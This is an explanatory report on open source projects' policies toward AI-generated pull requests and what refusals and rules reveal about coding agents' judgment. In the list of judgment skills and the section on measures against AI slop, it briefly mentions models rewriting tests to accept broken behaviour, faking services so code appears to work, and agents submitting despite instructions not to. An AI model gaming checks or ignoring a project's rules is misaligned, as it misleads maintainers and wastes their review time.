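# Open source maintainers' policies on AI-generated contributions as evidence about machine judgment

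## What happens when an AI-written change reaches an open source project?

Open source software is software whose source code anyone may read, copy and change. Volunteers and company employees develop much of it in public, often on GitHub, a website that hosts code and the discussion around it. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, and the project's maintainers decide whether to accept it.

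Since 2025 a growing share of these proposals has come from coding agents, AI systems that can read a codebase, edit it, run commands and submit the changes themselves. Maintainers have refused many of these proposals and written rules about them. Most of the rules are recent: of the 92 dedicated AI policy files that Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli tracked in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), 84 date from this year. The rules and refusals come from experienced engineers assessing machine work in real projects, but how much they reveal about what agents still judge badly depends on what happens between submission and the maintainer's decision.

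### From issue to verdict

Suppose a user of an open source calendar library finds that it crashes on any event without an end time. The user reports this as an issue, an entry in the project's public list of bugs and requests. Another person, or an AI agent, decides to fix it. Outsiders cannot edit the project directly, so the contributor makes a copy, called a fork, and edits that. The contributor saves the edits as one or more commits and opens a pull request (PR), which proposes the change to the project for review. The PR page shows the old and new code line by line, the contributor's description, and a comment thread.

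Opening the PR usually starts continuous integration (CI), the automatic builds and tests that run on each proposed change. Maintainers can configure GitHub to block a change until these checks pass and named reviewers approve, as Baltes, Cheong and Treude explain in *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026). Then a person reads the code. The reviewer may ask for changes, in which case the contributor revises the code and CI runs again, sometimes for several rounds. A maintainer then merges the PR, which means accepting it into the project's code, or closes it, with or without a written reason. Some PRs are never merged or closed and go stale.

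*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) identifies five roles for the pull request. It groups changes for testing and merging, lets people inspect them, preserves the reasons for a decision, records who proposed a change and who approved it, and lets strangers contribute. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026) describes companies using much the same procedure among their own teams and contractors. In open source, however, the reviewer has often never met the contributor and may never hear from them again.

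### What the maintainer decides

Continuous integration (CI) checks whether the code builds and passes the existing tests, so it can miss problems those tests don't cover. For example, a contributor could stop a calendar library from crashing by making it skip every event that has no end time. If no test covers such events, CI passes and users' appointments disappear without warning.

Besides checking that a change behaves correctly, reviewers have to assess its architectural fit, test coverage and long-term maintainability, as Afroz, Miller and colleagues point out in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026). For the calendar library, a maintainer would first ask whether the project wants the change at all. An event without an end time may be invalid data that should produce a clear error message, or another PR may already deal with the problem. The maintainer would then check where the patch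 fills in missing values, because if the library already does this somewhere else, there will be two places to keep in step. Upkeep matters too, because the maintainers have to keep the code working for years, even if the contributor leaves the day after the merge.

Somebody also has to take responsibility for the change. According to Hora and colleagues, traditional open source assumes that a patch has a human author who understands it and can vouch for where it came from, and that the author's effort will justify the reviewer's attention. Jim Bugwadia, founder of the Kyverno project, summarized the demand as "Own your commit" in a discussion that the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) published with an account of Kyverno's AI policy.

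Together, these make up a change's mergeability, meaning whether a maintainer would accept it, which is a separate question from whether it passes tests. A maintainer also has to take the time to look at the change before deciding. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveys 239 practitioners with code-review experience and separates a change's correctness from its reviewability, meaning whether it comes with enough context, evidence, scope control and human engagement to make reviewing it productive. A change can be hard to review even when it is correct if nobody explains it, and an author can make an unfinished change easy to review by being frank about what is missing. Before starting on an AI-authored PR, 66.5% of respondents wanted CI or tests to pass, 56.9% wanted a clear description, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known human would maintain the code.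 The most common reason for putting a PR off, chosen by 64.9%, was a vague or generic AI-generated description. Respondents picked these answers from a list, so the percentages show which reasons they endorse, and they may act differently when reviewing PRs.

### Why effort stopped working as a filter

Reviewing patches took a lot of work even before AI agents existed, but the load was bearable because writing a plausible patch also took a lot of work. A contributor had to install the project, find the relevant code and understand some of it, and most people with only a passing interest gave up along the way. Treude and Baltes quote the commit that introduced the AI policy of Ghostty, a terminal program, which described a "natural effort-based backpressure" that agents had removed. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) describes the problem more generally as the effort of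 producing one more contribution falling faster than the effort of assessing it.

Some made-up numbers show how strong the effect can be. Say a merged change is worth ten hours of work to a contributor, for the credit or for the working software. If the patch takes five hours to write, it is worth attempting only when the chance of a merge is at least one in two. Now let an agent cut the five hours to six minutes. A chance of one in a hundred is enough. If each review takes an hour, submissions at the old threshold cost maintainers two hours per merged change, and submissions at the new threshold cost a hundred. Nobody in this story has become lazier or less honest, and the reviewer is no slower. (Real contributors also care about their reputation, which pushes the other way.)

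The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, used to pay for security reports. Afroz and colleagues recount that the share of valid reports fell from roughly one in six to one in twenty or thirty as AI-generated ones arrived, and curl ended the payments in January 2026. At Kyverno, the first sign of a similar influx was a message in the maintainers' chat, reproduced by CNCF, that read "20 PRs opened in 15 minutes".

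Maintainers use the term "AI slop" for low-value AI output submitted with little or no human checking. Baltes and colleagues treat it as a tragedy of the commons, in which each user gains by taking more of a shared resource until it runs out. Here the resource is reviewers' time, which contributors use up without bearing the loss themselves.

Better output does not remove the problem. The same paper reports that by October 2026, curl's maintainer Daniel Stenberg found that hallucinated security reports had largely disappeared. Accurate AI-assisted reports were still arriving in high volume, often hundreds of lines long and repetitive. On the Linux kernel's security list, different people ran the same AI tools and sent in the same bugs. Even if each report was correct, the duplication made the list "almost entirely unmanageable", in Linus Torvalds's words.

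AI can also do part of the reviewing. Of the 200 respondents who gave Rahman and colleagues a substantive account of their changed habits, 18 mentioned using AI tools to check or sort PRs first. But GitHub warns that its own review tool raises false alarms and misses problems, so a person has to verify the comments. Baltes and colleagues argue that as long as a human must check or approve any part of a contribution, total review time grows with the number of contributions. That seems right, though how steeply review time grows depends on how much checking people feel safe leaving to AI.

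### From autocomplete to unattended pull requests

"AI-written" covers a wide range of AI involvement. At the low end, a tool suggests the next line or block while a developer types, and the developer accepts or rejects it. A developer can also paste in code from a chatbot. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model running in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a given goal. The model receives a task and outputs a request to open a file or run a command. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is complete. If a test suite is available, the agent can run it, read the failures and try again.

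Some developers approve every action an AI agent takes, while others hand over a bug report and get back a finished PR. Nadi (2026), in *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, examined 7,581 PRs by GitHub's Copilot agent with public session records and found no human intervention in 58% of them. When people did intervene, the median was two exchanges.

Changes range from AI-assisted work, which a person directs and submits, to agent-authored changes, where an agent produced substantially all of the work. The line between them is blurry because people can submit entirely agent-written code under their own names. Reviewers seldom know a change's provenance (who or what produced it, and how) for certain. They can rely on disclosure, which is a contributor's statement that AI was used, usually in the PR description or commit message. They can also guess from the style of the description,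 the commit history and the way the contributor answers questions.

Researchers counting agents on GitHub depend on similar clues, such as configuration files and the co-author lines that many agents add to commits. Users can switch some of these off, and autocomplete leaves none. Robbes and colleagues found agent use in 22% to 29% of 128,018 projects in February 2026. Their follow-up with April data, *Agentic Very Much!* (2026), found it in 26% to 33% of the older projects and 72% to 76% of projects started since the end of August 2025. A project counts if it has a single trace, so these figures show how widespread agents are but give little indication of how much of the code they write.

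The best-known figure on agent-written PRs comes from GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). Agents wrote the first drafts of more than 40% of the PRs opened in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That share amounted to 110 million PRs. It is a minimum because it counts only agents that GitHub could detect, as Rojas notes in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (2026). But GitHub's totals generally include private repositories, where companies review their own staff's work. Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding agents, sampled 1,990 recent public PRs and found a visible agent mark on 17.8%. Public PRs are closer to what open source maintainers see, although many public repositories are one-person projects with no reviewers.

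### Judgment, and what a refusal can show

Judgment here means deciding what is worth changing, how far to go, what fits the project, whether the work is sound, and when to stop or ask. The working list below, made for this report, splits judgment into smaller parts so that rules, refusals and experiments are easier to compare.

- Choosing a problem worth solving. Somebody wants the change, and nobody has already made it.
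- Finding the cause rather than the symptom. Baltes and colleagues give the example of a model that masks a timing bug by adding a delay.
- Limiting scope. A fix for missing end times does not also reorganise the file it sits in.
- Following local conventions, including the ones that no document records.
- Checking one's own work. The same authors mention a model that rewrites a test so that it accepts the broken behaviour, and a developer's account of an AI that invented external services and then built stand-ins for them, so that everything appeared to fit together.
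- Knowing when not to submit, which includes asking first.
- Responding to criticism, by fixing the code or by giving a good reason to leave it alone.

The agent doesn't always make all of these judgments. When a person picks the issue, has an agent write the patch and submits it, a pointless PR is the person's mistake. An agent free to act on its own in a repository could submit a PR with identical code, and then the mistake would be the agent's.

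Refusals are also hard to interpret in all the evidence on this subject, because a refusal can reflect the code, the sender, the reviewer's time or a principle. Only a refusal over the code is direct evidence about the agent. Ghostty automatically closes PRs from people whom no maintainer has vouched for, whatever the code is like. GitHub lets projects cap the number of open PRs from outsiders, which limits the demand on reviewers' time. About 15% of the AI policies that Hora and colleagues classified forbid AI in code contributions, even if the patch is flawless. The repository of OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex, takes no outside code because the agent is good at the work. In a phrase that Treude and Baltes quote, implementation "is comparatively straightforward with the help of Codex itself".

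Projects also rejected many human contributions before agents arrived. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which common reasons included duplicated work and a mismatch with the project's direction. Both reasons bear on judgment, since they concern the choice of problem. Workload and judgment can also overlap as reasons for rejection. A maintainer who closes a 3,000-line PR for lack of time is complaining about workload, but the contributor, human or AI, chose to submit a change of that size.

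Researchers would call this a problem of construct validity, meaning that a measure may not capture the quality it is used to measure. A merge rate is a poor measure of judgment if maintainers refuse many changes for reasons other than poor judgment. Merges can also mislead, because a merge that nobody reviewed is weak evidence that the change was good. Faros AI, an analytics vendor, reported that organisations merged 31.3% more PRs without any review in their periods of highest AI adoption than in their periods of lowest adoption. Treude and Baltes warn that this figure is uncertain. It comes from PR records, and a developer who reviews a change in a conversation with an agent may leave no comment on the PR, so the records can miss a careful review.

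Some projects are missing from the records. Ladybird, a web browser project, now accepts code changes only from its maintainers, and other projects have turned PRs off completely, which removes them from any sample of new PRs. If the missing projects tend to be stricter about what they accept, merge rates from the remaining projects will make agents look better than they are.

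## What do projects' AI policies allow, forbid and require?

A written policy states in advance what a project will accept, so it is easier to interpret than a PR that a maintainer closed without comment. Hora and colleagues searched for such policies in the 2,000 most-starred GitHub repositories that were still active in 2026. (Users star repositories to bookmark them, so stars are a rough measure of popularity.) The researchers looked in dedicated policy files, contributor guides, and configuration files such as AGENTS.md, which coding agents read for instructions. They found policies in 245 repositories, then added those of 36 well-known projects and organisations, such as the Linux kernel and the Apache Software Foundation, for a total of 281.

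The three authors divided the policies among themselves and classified each one on six dimensions: AI use in code, AI use in communication, AI use in issues and security reports, disclosure, accountability and human involvement. As a check, two of them independently classified the same 30 policies and agreed on 162 of 180 labels, or 90%. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, since one label dominates several dimensions. Still, most policies seem clear enough for two readers to understand them the same way.

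### Permission with conditions

Most policies (83.3%) let contributors use AI to write code, with 76.2% permitting it and 7.1% encouraging it, while 14.9% forbid it. About two thirds (67.3%) require a high level of human involvement, which generally means that contributors must understand, test and be able to explain what they submit. Only three policies accept full automation. Nearly half (48.8%) require contributors to disclose AI use, and 43.4% make the human contributor accountable for the change, though no policy releases contributors from that responsibility.

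These percentages describe only projects that have a policy. The search found no policy in 1,755 of the 2,000 repositories, so a contributor to a popular project will usually find no AI rule. The count leaves out maintainers who receive few AI-written PRs or handle them under the ordinary rules.

Two of the same researchers had published a smaller survey in May, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), which found 118 policies in the top 1,000 repositories. Of these, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 22% discouraged them, 51% required disclosure and 74% required a human in the loop. Hora and colleagues compare that 78% with the 83.3% in their larger survey and see no early sign that policies are becoming more restrictive.

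The comparison can't show much of a trend, because both the sample and the categories changed. The later study includes less popular projects and adds the 36 chosen projects. It also includes policies from agent configuration files, which maintainers who dislike agents have little reason to keep. The restrictive category was "discouraged" in the first study, which included Mastodon's statement that its maintainers "generally do not encourage" AI-assisted contributions, but "forbidden" in the second. The change in categories matters even more for the friendlier policies. In the first study 51% of policies "welcomed" AI, and in the second 7.1% "encouraged" it. This doesn't show that maintainers became much less friendly to AI over the summer, because the first study counted the TypeScript team's remark that using AI tools was "acceptable" as welcoming it.

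The analyst firm RedMonk collected policies by hand for *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* (2026). The collection began with 32 organisations and grew to 86 or 87 as readers sent in more. Of these, 72 have a formal policy. RedMonk finds that most formal policies permit AI, but under very different conditions. Bans first clustered in low-level systems software such as the NetBSD operating system, then spread to desktop programs such as the image editor GIMP.

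A collection like this favours policies that people have heard about, and it counts a foundation responsible for many projects as one organisation. But it includes projects that a ranking by GitHub stars can miss, such as GIMP and Forgejo, which are both on RedMonk's list of bans and develop their code on other sites. Projects that avoid GitHub are probably also more hostile to AI, and if so, 14.9% is too low for open source as a whole. Even so, in each survey most projects with a policy accept AI-written code on conditions.

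### Why policies restrict AI prose more than AI code

Policies treat communication, meaning comments, discussions, code reviews and feedback, quite differently from code. The percentages below come from Hora and colleagues.

| Use of AI in | Permit or encourage | Forbid | No guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code contributions | 83.3% | 14.9% | 1.8% |
| Communication | 14.6% | 27.8% | 57.7% |
| Issues, bugs and security reports | 16.7% | 14.6% | 68.7% |

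Blanket bans on AI account for only some of the 78 policies that forbid it in communication. Forty-two policies forbid AI in code, and five give no guidance on code. Even if all 47 of these forbid AI in communication, at least 31 other policies forbid it there but accept AI-generated code.

These rules more likely exist because maintainers use comments to learn about the contributor than because AI writes comments badly. Language models wrote fluent prose well before they could write a working patch. CI can test code no matter who wrote it, but a reviewer who asks "why did you change this function?" is partly checking whether the contributor knows the answer. If the contributor pastes the question into a chatbot and pastes back the reply, the reviewer learns only the chatbot's answer, which they could have gotten directly. Explaining a change in one's own words also takes some effort, which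 restores a little of the filter that agents removed.

The exceptions fit this explanation. The *AI Policy* of SearXNG, a search engine, requires contributors to write issues and PR descriptions entirely themselves, but lets non-native speakers use AI to translate text they wrote themselves. AI Contribution Policies' *Human Voice* (2026), a ready-made policy for any project to adopt, allows AI-written code but requires contributors to write everything else in their own words, and states that grammar and spelling do not matter.

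A preview version of the *AI Policy* of Twisted, a Python networking library, bans AI output in both code and prose. It bans AI code mainly because the copyright status of AI output is unsettled, and AI prose mainly because an AI user can produce text faster than other people can read it.

Bans on AI prose mostly concern accountability and workload, but they include one complaint about the quality of the writing. The AI Contribution Policies template calls AI summaries "long-winded, dense, and often inaccurate". That complaint is relevant to machine judgment because summarizing well requires knowing what a busy reader needs. The two-to-one ratio of bans to permissions probably exaggerates maintainers' hostility to AI comments, since those who had no trouble with them had little reason to write a rule.

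### How disclosure rules work

Policies that require disclosure often specify where it should go. Of the 105 locations Hora and colleagues counted, 68 were the PR description and 28 were the commit message. A disclosure in a commit message becomes part of the project's permanent history and is copied along with the code, whereas one in a PR description stays on the hosting site.

Policies vary more in what they require contributors to disclose. Of 122 stated requirements, 56 were for a description of how the contributor used AI, 40 for the name of the agent, 16 for the extent of its role and nine for the model version. Many policies apply only to "significant" or "substantial" use and don't define those terms. The game engine Godot is unusual in giving a number. Its maintainers presume that a change of under 15 lines is trivial. Contributors to Kornia, a computer vision library, choose between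 the labels human-written, AI-assisted and AI-generated. Kornia's maintainers acknowledge that the last two overlap and promise not to punish anyone for choosing the wrong one.

Supporters of disclosure give two main reasons for it. It warns the reviewer that the submitter may understand the code less well than someone who wrote it by hand, and it lets a project find AI-written code later if some of it turns out to reproduce copyrighted training data. The developers of the ClickHouse database see no need for disclosure, and Hora and Robbes quote them comparing AI to an ordinary tool such as a keyboard. The maintainers of Deno, which runs JavaScript programs, promise no penalty for using AI but reject PRs when they suspect undisclosed use, so a contributor whose own writing resembles a chatbot's could have a PR rejected by mistake.

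Projects have contradictory rules about trailers, which are labelled lines at the end of a commit message, in a fixed format that software can search for. Many agents add the co-author trailer, "Co-authored-by", by default. The Apache Kafka project accepts this trailer as disclosure. RustPython's maintainers forbid it and require an "Assisted-by" trailer naming the tool and model. Contributors to the Python library Requests may use AI, but must remove any AI co-author line and "take full ownership of every line". An agent that adds the co-author line by default therefore complies with Kafka's policy but breaks the other two.

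This is partly a disagreement about what an author is. A co-author shares responsibility, and some maintainers don't want a contributor to share it with a program that nobody can hold to account. The choice also affects counts of agent use that rely on such traces. If everyone follows the rules at Requests, its AI-written commits will look human-written.

### The Linux kernel's attribution line

Contributors to the Linux kernel add a "Signed-off-by" line to each patch to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement that they have the right to submit the code. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel's contribution guide, says that AI agents must never add this line because only humans can legally certify the DCO. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, check its licensing and take full responsibility. The rules shipped with Linux 7.0, according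 to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*.

A separate "Assisted-by" line records the AI's help. Originally it had to name the agent and the model version, and the documentation gave "Claude:claude-3-opus" as an example. In July 2026 the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed replacing both with "LLM", for large language model. He argued in the patch, *coding-assistants* (2026), that the names were free advertising for proprietary software companies and carried little useful information. Jeff Layton, another kernel developer, wanted to drop the line. He said that not everyone followed the rule and that nobody had made clear what the information was for.

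Several people then discussed what the tag was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, did not care what it contained but wanted to keep it as a sign that a patch "needs to be evaluated differently" from one made only by a person. Another participant saw no use in the tag, because all that mattered was a proper patch that passed review. In a message that Stoakes (2026) quotes, Laurent Pinchart suggested adding a note on what the AI had done, such as generating test cases, and thought most people in the discussion cared about that above all.

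Jonathan Corbet, who handled the patch, hesitated to apply it without a consensus. He said that at least one maintainer had been removing the tags from patches before accepting them. The documentation now has Brauner's shorter form, "Assisted-by: LLM".

The exchange is useful evidence because experienced reviewers disagreed openly about whether origin should matter. Kroah-Hartman thinks the whole purpose of the tag is to change how people review. But if reviewers look harder at tagged patches, they will find more faults in them even when the code is no worse. The shorter tag also omits model names, so nobody can tell from the kernel's history whether patches from newer models get through review more easily than patches from older ones.

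### Ten measures against AI slop

Hora and colleagues also recorded what maintainers threaten to do about AI slop. They found 188 measures of ten kinds. Closing pull requests accounts for 91 of the measures (48%), but those 91 come from at most a third of the policies.

| Measure | Count | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the PR with little or no review | 91 | 48.4% | rqlite may close apparent slop without comment |
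| Ban or block the user | 39 | 20.8% | Oxc bans people who repeatedly submit slop |
| Disallow autonomous agents | 26 | 13.8% | Zed takes no contributions from them |
| Restrict new or outside contributors | 9 | 4.8% | Mypy closes newcomers' PRs that are mostly AI-written with little human input |
| Require approval before a PR | 6 | 3.2% | Docusaurus requires it for significant changes |
| Add instructions for agents | 4 | 2.1% | llama.cpp tells autonomous agents to stop and stay away |
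| Label the PR | 4 | 2.1% | Vitest uses "maybe automated" and closes the PR after three days unless a person replies |
| Limit the number of PRs | 3 | 1.6% | Kilo Code allows three open at a time |
| Stop accepting PRs | 3 | 1.6% | PocketBase takes them only from existing collaborators |
| Denounce the user | 3 | 1.6% | Ghostty keeps a public list |

Almost half of these measures consist of closing the PR quickly. This saves the maintainer time, but anyone who later studies the rejected PRs will find little record of what was wrong with the code, and many will have no stated reason at all. Some closures will also be mistakes, because a maintainer who closes a PR for looking like slop hasn't checked whether it works.

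Of the 188 measures, 47 (a quarter) apply regardless of what the code is like. These are bans on autonomous agents, restrictions on newcomers, requirements for prior approval, limits on pull requests and closures to outside contributions.

More projects exclude autonomous agents than the 26 explicit bans suggest, because the 189 policies that require high human involvement include conditions an unattended agent cannot meet, such as having a person who understands the change. Instructions addressed to agents work only if the agent reads the file and obeys. An agent that reads "do not contribute" and opens a PR anyway has shown poor judgment about when not to submit, however good its patch.

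### How Ghostty's rules changed

Policies change quickly. Of the 92 dedicated policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked, 51% had been revised at least once. Only 31 of the 196 commits to these files clearly explained the change, and the most common reasons were tighter quality control and clearer disclosure. According to codenote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop*, the maintainers of llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, changed their rules six times between November 2025 and March 2026. The developers of NetBox, a network management tool, relaxed their rules by replacing a ban on AI-generated PRs with guidance for agents.

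The rules at Ghostty, the terminal program, went through several stages in six months. In August 2025 its founder, Mitchell Hashimoto, began requiring contributors to disclose AI use. He called disclosure "a common courtesy", as quoted in freetonik's *GitHub Discussion on Requiring AI Tool Disclosure for Code Contributions*. Reviewers then knew what to expect, but they had no fewer pull requests to review.

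In January 2026, Hashimoto announced a much stricter rule in *Updated AI usage policy for contributions* (mitchellh, 2026). Outsiders could now use AI only on accepted issues, problems the maintainers had already agreed to fix. Maintainers would close any other AI-generated PR at once and ban people who sent bad ones. Hashimoto estimated that bad contributions had increased tenfold or more, and described the policy as "anti-idiot" rather than anti-AI. When a user suggested that contributors name the model as well as the tool, he replied that he mainly needed to know that AI was involved. He hoped to eventually require full transcripts of AI sessions.

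In February, Ghostty began vouching for newcomers. Under its current contributing guide, first-time contributors must open a discussion that briefly describes the proposed change in their own voice, without AI. If a maintainer approves, they reply with "!vouch", which exempts the contributor's PRs from automatic closure. People who contributed before the system existed must also go through it. The project adds contributors who repeatedly break the rules or send poor work to a public list of offenders, which other projects can also use to block them.

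These later rules apply to everyone. Ghostty's *AI Usage Policy* no longer includes the accepted-issue rule, and the contributing guide now applies a softer version to all PRs. Maintainers may close a PR that nobody discussed first, or leave it waiting indefinitely. Contributors must still disclose AI use and understand every change. But the main barrier is now whether a maintainer trusts the person and has agreed to the work, rather than how the person wrote the patch, which is difficult to check.

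Ghostty's maintainers are exempt from the AI rules because, according to the policy, "they've proven themselves trustworthy to apply good judgment". Many of them use AI every day and have built parts of Ghostty with it. Outsiders presumably have much the same tools, so the difference in results must come largely from what the person adds, such as choosing a sensible task, knowing the codebase and throwing away bad output. The comparison isn't controlled, since maintainers pick work they understand and nobody sees their failed attempts, but it suggests that agents in early 2026 still depended on people for much of this judgment. The policy describes the strict rules as necessary "until either the people get better, the AI gets better, or both".

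### Codeberg's ban on mostly AI-written projects

Hosting sites have also begun to set rules. Codeberg is a German non-profit association that hosts free and open source projects as an alternative to GitHub. In July 2026 its members voted 358 to 144, with 14 abstentions, to add a clause to its terms of use barring projects that consist mostly of code written by generative AI tools. The clause gives two reasons: unclear copyright status and a lack of safeguards against harmful code. Linuxiac's *Codeberg Git Hosting Platform Bans Projects Mostly Written by Generative AI* also reports the copyright concern.

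Codeberg's own explanation, *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs*, also objects to the energy and water that data centres use, to AI companies' crawlers overloading Codeberg's servers, and to the price of storage, with one type of drive rising from €700 to €3,700. It describes AI-built projects that have one developer and hardly any users but consume as much computing as some of the largest community projects on the site. None of these objections depends on the quality of AI-written code.

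The clause applies to whole projects and leaves decisions about individual contributions to each project's maintainers. Under Codeberg's informal guidelines, a project with an active community or a long history before AI is unlikely to have a problem, even if its maintainers have accepted some AI-written changes. Codeberg discourages small experiments that use few resources, but will probably tolerate them. It may no longer welcome projects that agents created autonomously, or users who send AI contributions to projects that forbid them. Moderators do not plan mass deletions or much automatic scanning. In August, SourceHut (2026), another hosting service, announced that it would also change its terms after discussing limits on generative AI with its users.

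The programmer Armin Ronacher accepts that Codeberg has the right to make such a rule, but doubts that anyone can apply "mostly" consistently. He could not say what percentage of his own recent work an AI had written. Codeberg's guidelines partly avoid this difficulty by relying on what a moderator can see, such as a project's history, community and use of storage. In practice, a large, abandoned AI-built project is at far more risk than a popular one with the same share of AI code.

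## Which of the rules are about the machine's judgment?

Codeberg's objections to energy use and the price of disks would still apply if every AI-built project on the site were excellent. Most projects have more mixed motives, and a single ban can rest on copyright, overwork and bad code. Two studies from 2026 collected the reasons projects give.

### The reasons projects give

Yang, He and Zhou's *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) examines the rules of 67 projects as they stood in February 2026. The study started from the 800 most-starred repositories on GitHub, found 37 projects with explicit AI rules, and followed links from those to 30 more. Maintainers' concerns fell into seven areas: reviewing code, AI-written comments, sorting through issues, security reports, cash rewards that encourage false reports, copyright, and hosting sites that push AI features on their users. Two of the complaints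 about reviewing code are directly about judgment. Maintainers object to changes nobody asked for and to changes that look polished but don't work. Other complaints in that area are about contributors who can't explain their code and about having too little time to review.

The researchers then identified each project's main approach. Fourteen projects (21%) are prohibitionist, meaning they hold that AI output should not enter review at all. Forty (60%) set boundaries and demand accountability, allowing AI-written work if, for example, a person discloses it and takes responsibility for it. Thirteen (19%) put quality first and apply their ordinary standards however the contributor wrote the code. Two researchers classified the projects independently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They disagreed mostly about whether a project had written special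 rules for AI or restated its usual ones.

Yang and colleagues also list 12 strategies for carrying out these approaches. Projects exclude AI work, require disclosure, require clean licensing, hold a person accountable, demand evidence such as test logs, write instructions for agents, limit the scope of changes, limit the queue, ban offenders, guard their security channels, move to another site, or remove cash rewards. Many of these are older than coding agents, since projects already wanted small, tested and properly licensed patches from people. Because those rules already applied to human experts, they aren't evidence that agents fall short of experts.

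Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, combined the 118 policies from Hora and Robbes's survey with a volunteer-made list of 106, which gave 209 projects after they removed duplicates. Claude classified the policies first, and the researchers then checked every case by hand. They counted 42 projects that prohibit AI contributions and 34 that regulate them by accepting AI-written work only from contributors who understand it and take responsibility for it.

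| Stated reason | Projects that prohibit (42) | Projects that regulate (34) |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers' workload | 34 | 30 |
| Code quality | 33 | 34 |
| Contributor must understand the change | not counted separately | 34 |
| Copyright and licensing | 24 | 9 |
| Certifying authorship | 15 | not counted separately |
| Trust or dialogue between people | 15 | 14 |
| Contributors' learning | 14 | 12 |
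| Ethics, including labour and energy | 8 | not counted separately |
| Security | 3 | not counted separately |

Bans are weaker evidence about agents than they seem. Quality is nearly the most common reason for a ban, but most projects give several reasons, and all of them are counted equally. When Robles and German reduced each of the 42 projects' bans to its main reason, they got 18 for quality and upkeep, 16 for legal uncertainty and eight for ethics. The last two groups, 24 projects in all, would still have their main reason for a ban even if agents became excellent.

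These numbers are rough. The paper illustrates the reasons for prohibition with quotations from Ghostty, which accepts disclosed AI work, and from Jellyfin, a media server the paper elsewhere lists as allowing disclosed AI code. The researchers also found no stated reasons among the projects that permit AI, so the collected reasons are mostly complaints.

### Would the rule survive better agents?

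A useful test for any rule is whether the project would keep it if agents' judgment were as good as an expert contributor's. Such an agent would pick problems worth solving, fit its changes to the project, check them properly and know when to ask. Everything else would stay the same, including the unsettled law on AI output, the small number of volunteer reviewers and the fact that anyone can run the agent.

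If the project would drop the rule under those conditions, its maintainers must believe that today's agents fall short, though that belief could be wrong or two years old. If the project would keep the rule, another reason is enough to support it, although the maintainers may also think the code is bad. So it helps to apply the test to each reason separately.

Workload is the hardest reason to classify. Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, describes the bug tracker of QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another. One account filed 120 seemingly valid issues in a few minutes. Another report ran to nearly 4,000 words and came with its own test program. Its point, which took a while to work out, was that QEMU can abort if someone tampers with the data it receives while moving a virtual machine. Bennée couldn't tell whether this was a critical problem.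 An expert reporter would have explained in a paragraph how serious it was, so some of the reading time was due to poor judgment. But even 120 excellent reports would take days to read, so a project might well keep its limits on volume.

### Copyright and certification at Gentoo, NetBSD and QEMU

Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned AI-made contributions early. Its council voted unanimously on 14 April 2024 to forbid any content created with the help of AI language tools (Górny, 2024). The council can revisit the motion if somebody makes a case for a tool that raises no copyright, ethical or quality concerns. An agent with expert judgment would meet only the quality condition, so the ban would still apply to it.

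Even the quality objection was partly about people. According to heise's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code*, Górny thought language models could help someone who knew the subject, but he did not trust every contributor to use them well, because the models are "really good at producing plausible-looking nonsense". His complaint is about judgment, but it is dated because it concerns the tools of early 2024, before coding agents were submitting many pull requests.

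NetBSD presumes that code from a language model is "tainted", and developers may not commit it without written approval from the project's core group. Yang and colleagues quote the February 2026 version of this rule and classify it under provenance and licensing. The wording supports that classification, because the rule governs committing, which only developers with direct access can do, and the project already trusts those developers to judge code. A better agent would not resolve the question of who owns the code.

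QEMU explains its legal reasoning most fully. Its *docs* patch set out a complete ban in June 2025. Like Linux, QEMU uses the Developer Certificate of Origin, which requires contributors to certify that they created the work and have the right to submit it, based it on work under a suitable licence, or received it from someone who certified the same. QEMU's *Code provenance* notes that training data often includes code under restrictive or incompatible licences, and that the legal status of what the models produce is unsettled, so it's unclear how a contributor could honestly sign. Programming skill doesn't solve this problem, because even an excellent patch can reproduce somebody else's code.

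The document adds that the policy "may evolve as AI tools mature", and QEMU's developers have since argued about how much it should change. In September 2025, Bonzini's *docs/code-provenance* proposed an exception for changes with little creative content, where the creativity lies in deciding what to change rather than how. In May 2026, Bonzini's *docs/devel* proposed relaxing the policy further, so that contributors could use AI for mechanical changes, documentation, tests, and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. Core code would stay off-limits unless a maintainer agreed beforehand.

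This proposal is close to a real run of the test, because tools had improved and the law had not caught up. According to the patch, a blanket ban was easy to maintain while AI output was "rarely usable on its own" but is harder to justify now, and projects accepting AI work had not met serious legal trouble. The remaining ban covers code that would be hard to remove if a copyright problem emerged years later, and the limits also keep reviewing down.

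Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, objected to letting individual maintainers make exceptions. If the aim was to save reviewers' time, a maintainer could reasonably volunteer that time. But if the aim was to limit how much code QEMU might later have to remove, one maintainer shouldn't be able to waive that limit for the whole project. Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer could recognise code so specific to QEMU that accidental copying was very unlikely. Maydell's way of reasoning from exceptions to aims works on other policies too, because a rule's exceptions often show its purpose better than its preamble does.

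QEMU had probably not adopted the proposal by late summer. In the July copy of *Code provenance*, QEMU still declined all AI-generated content, and in August it still used the document's old title rather than the one in Bonzini's patch.

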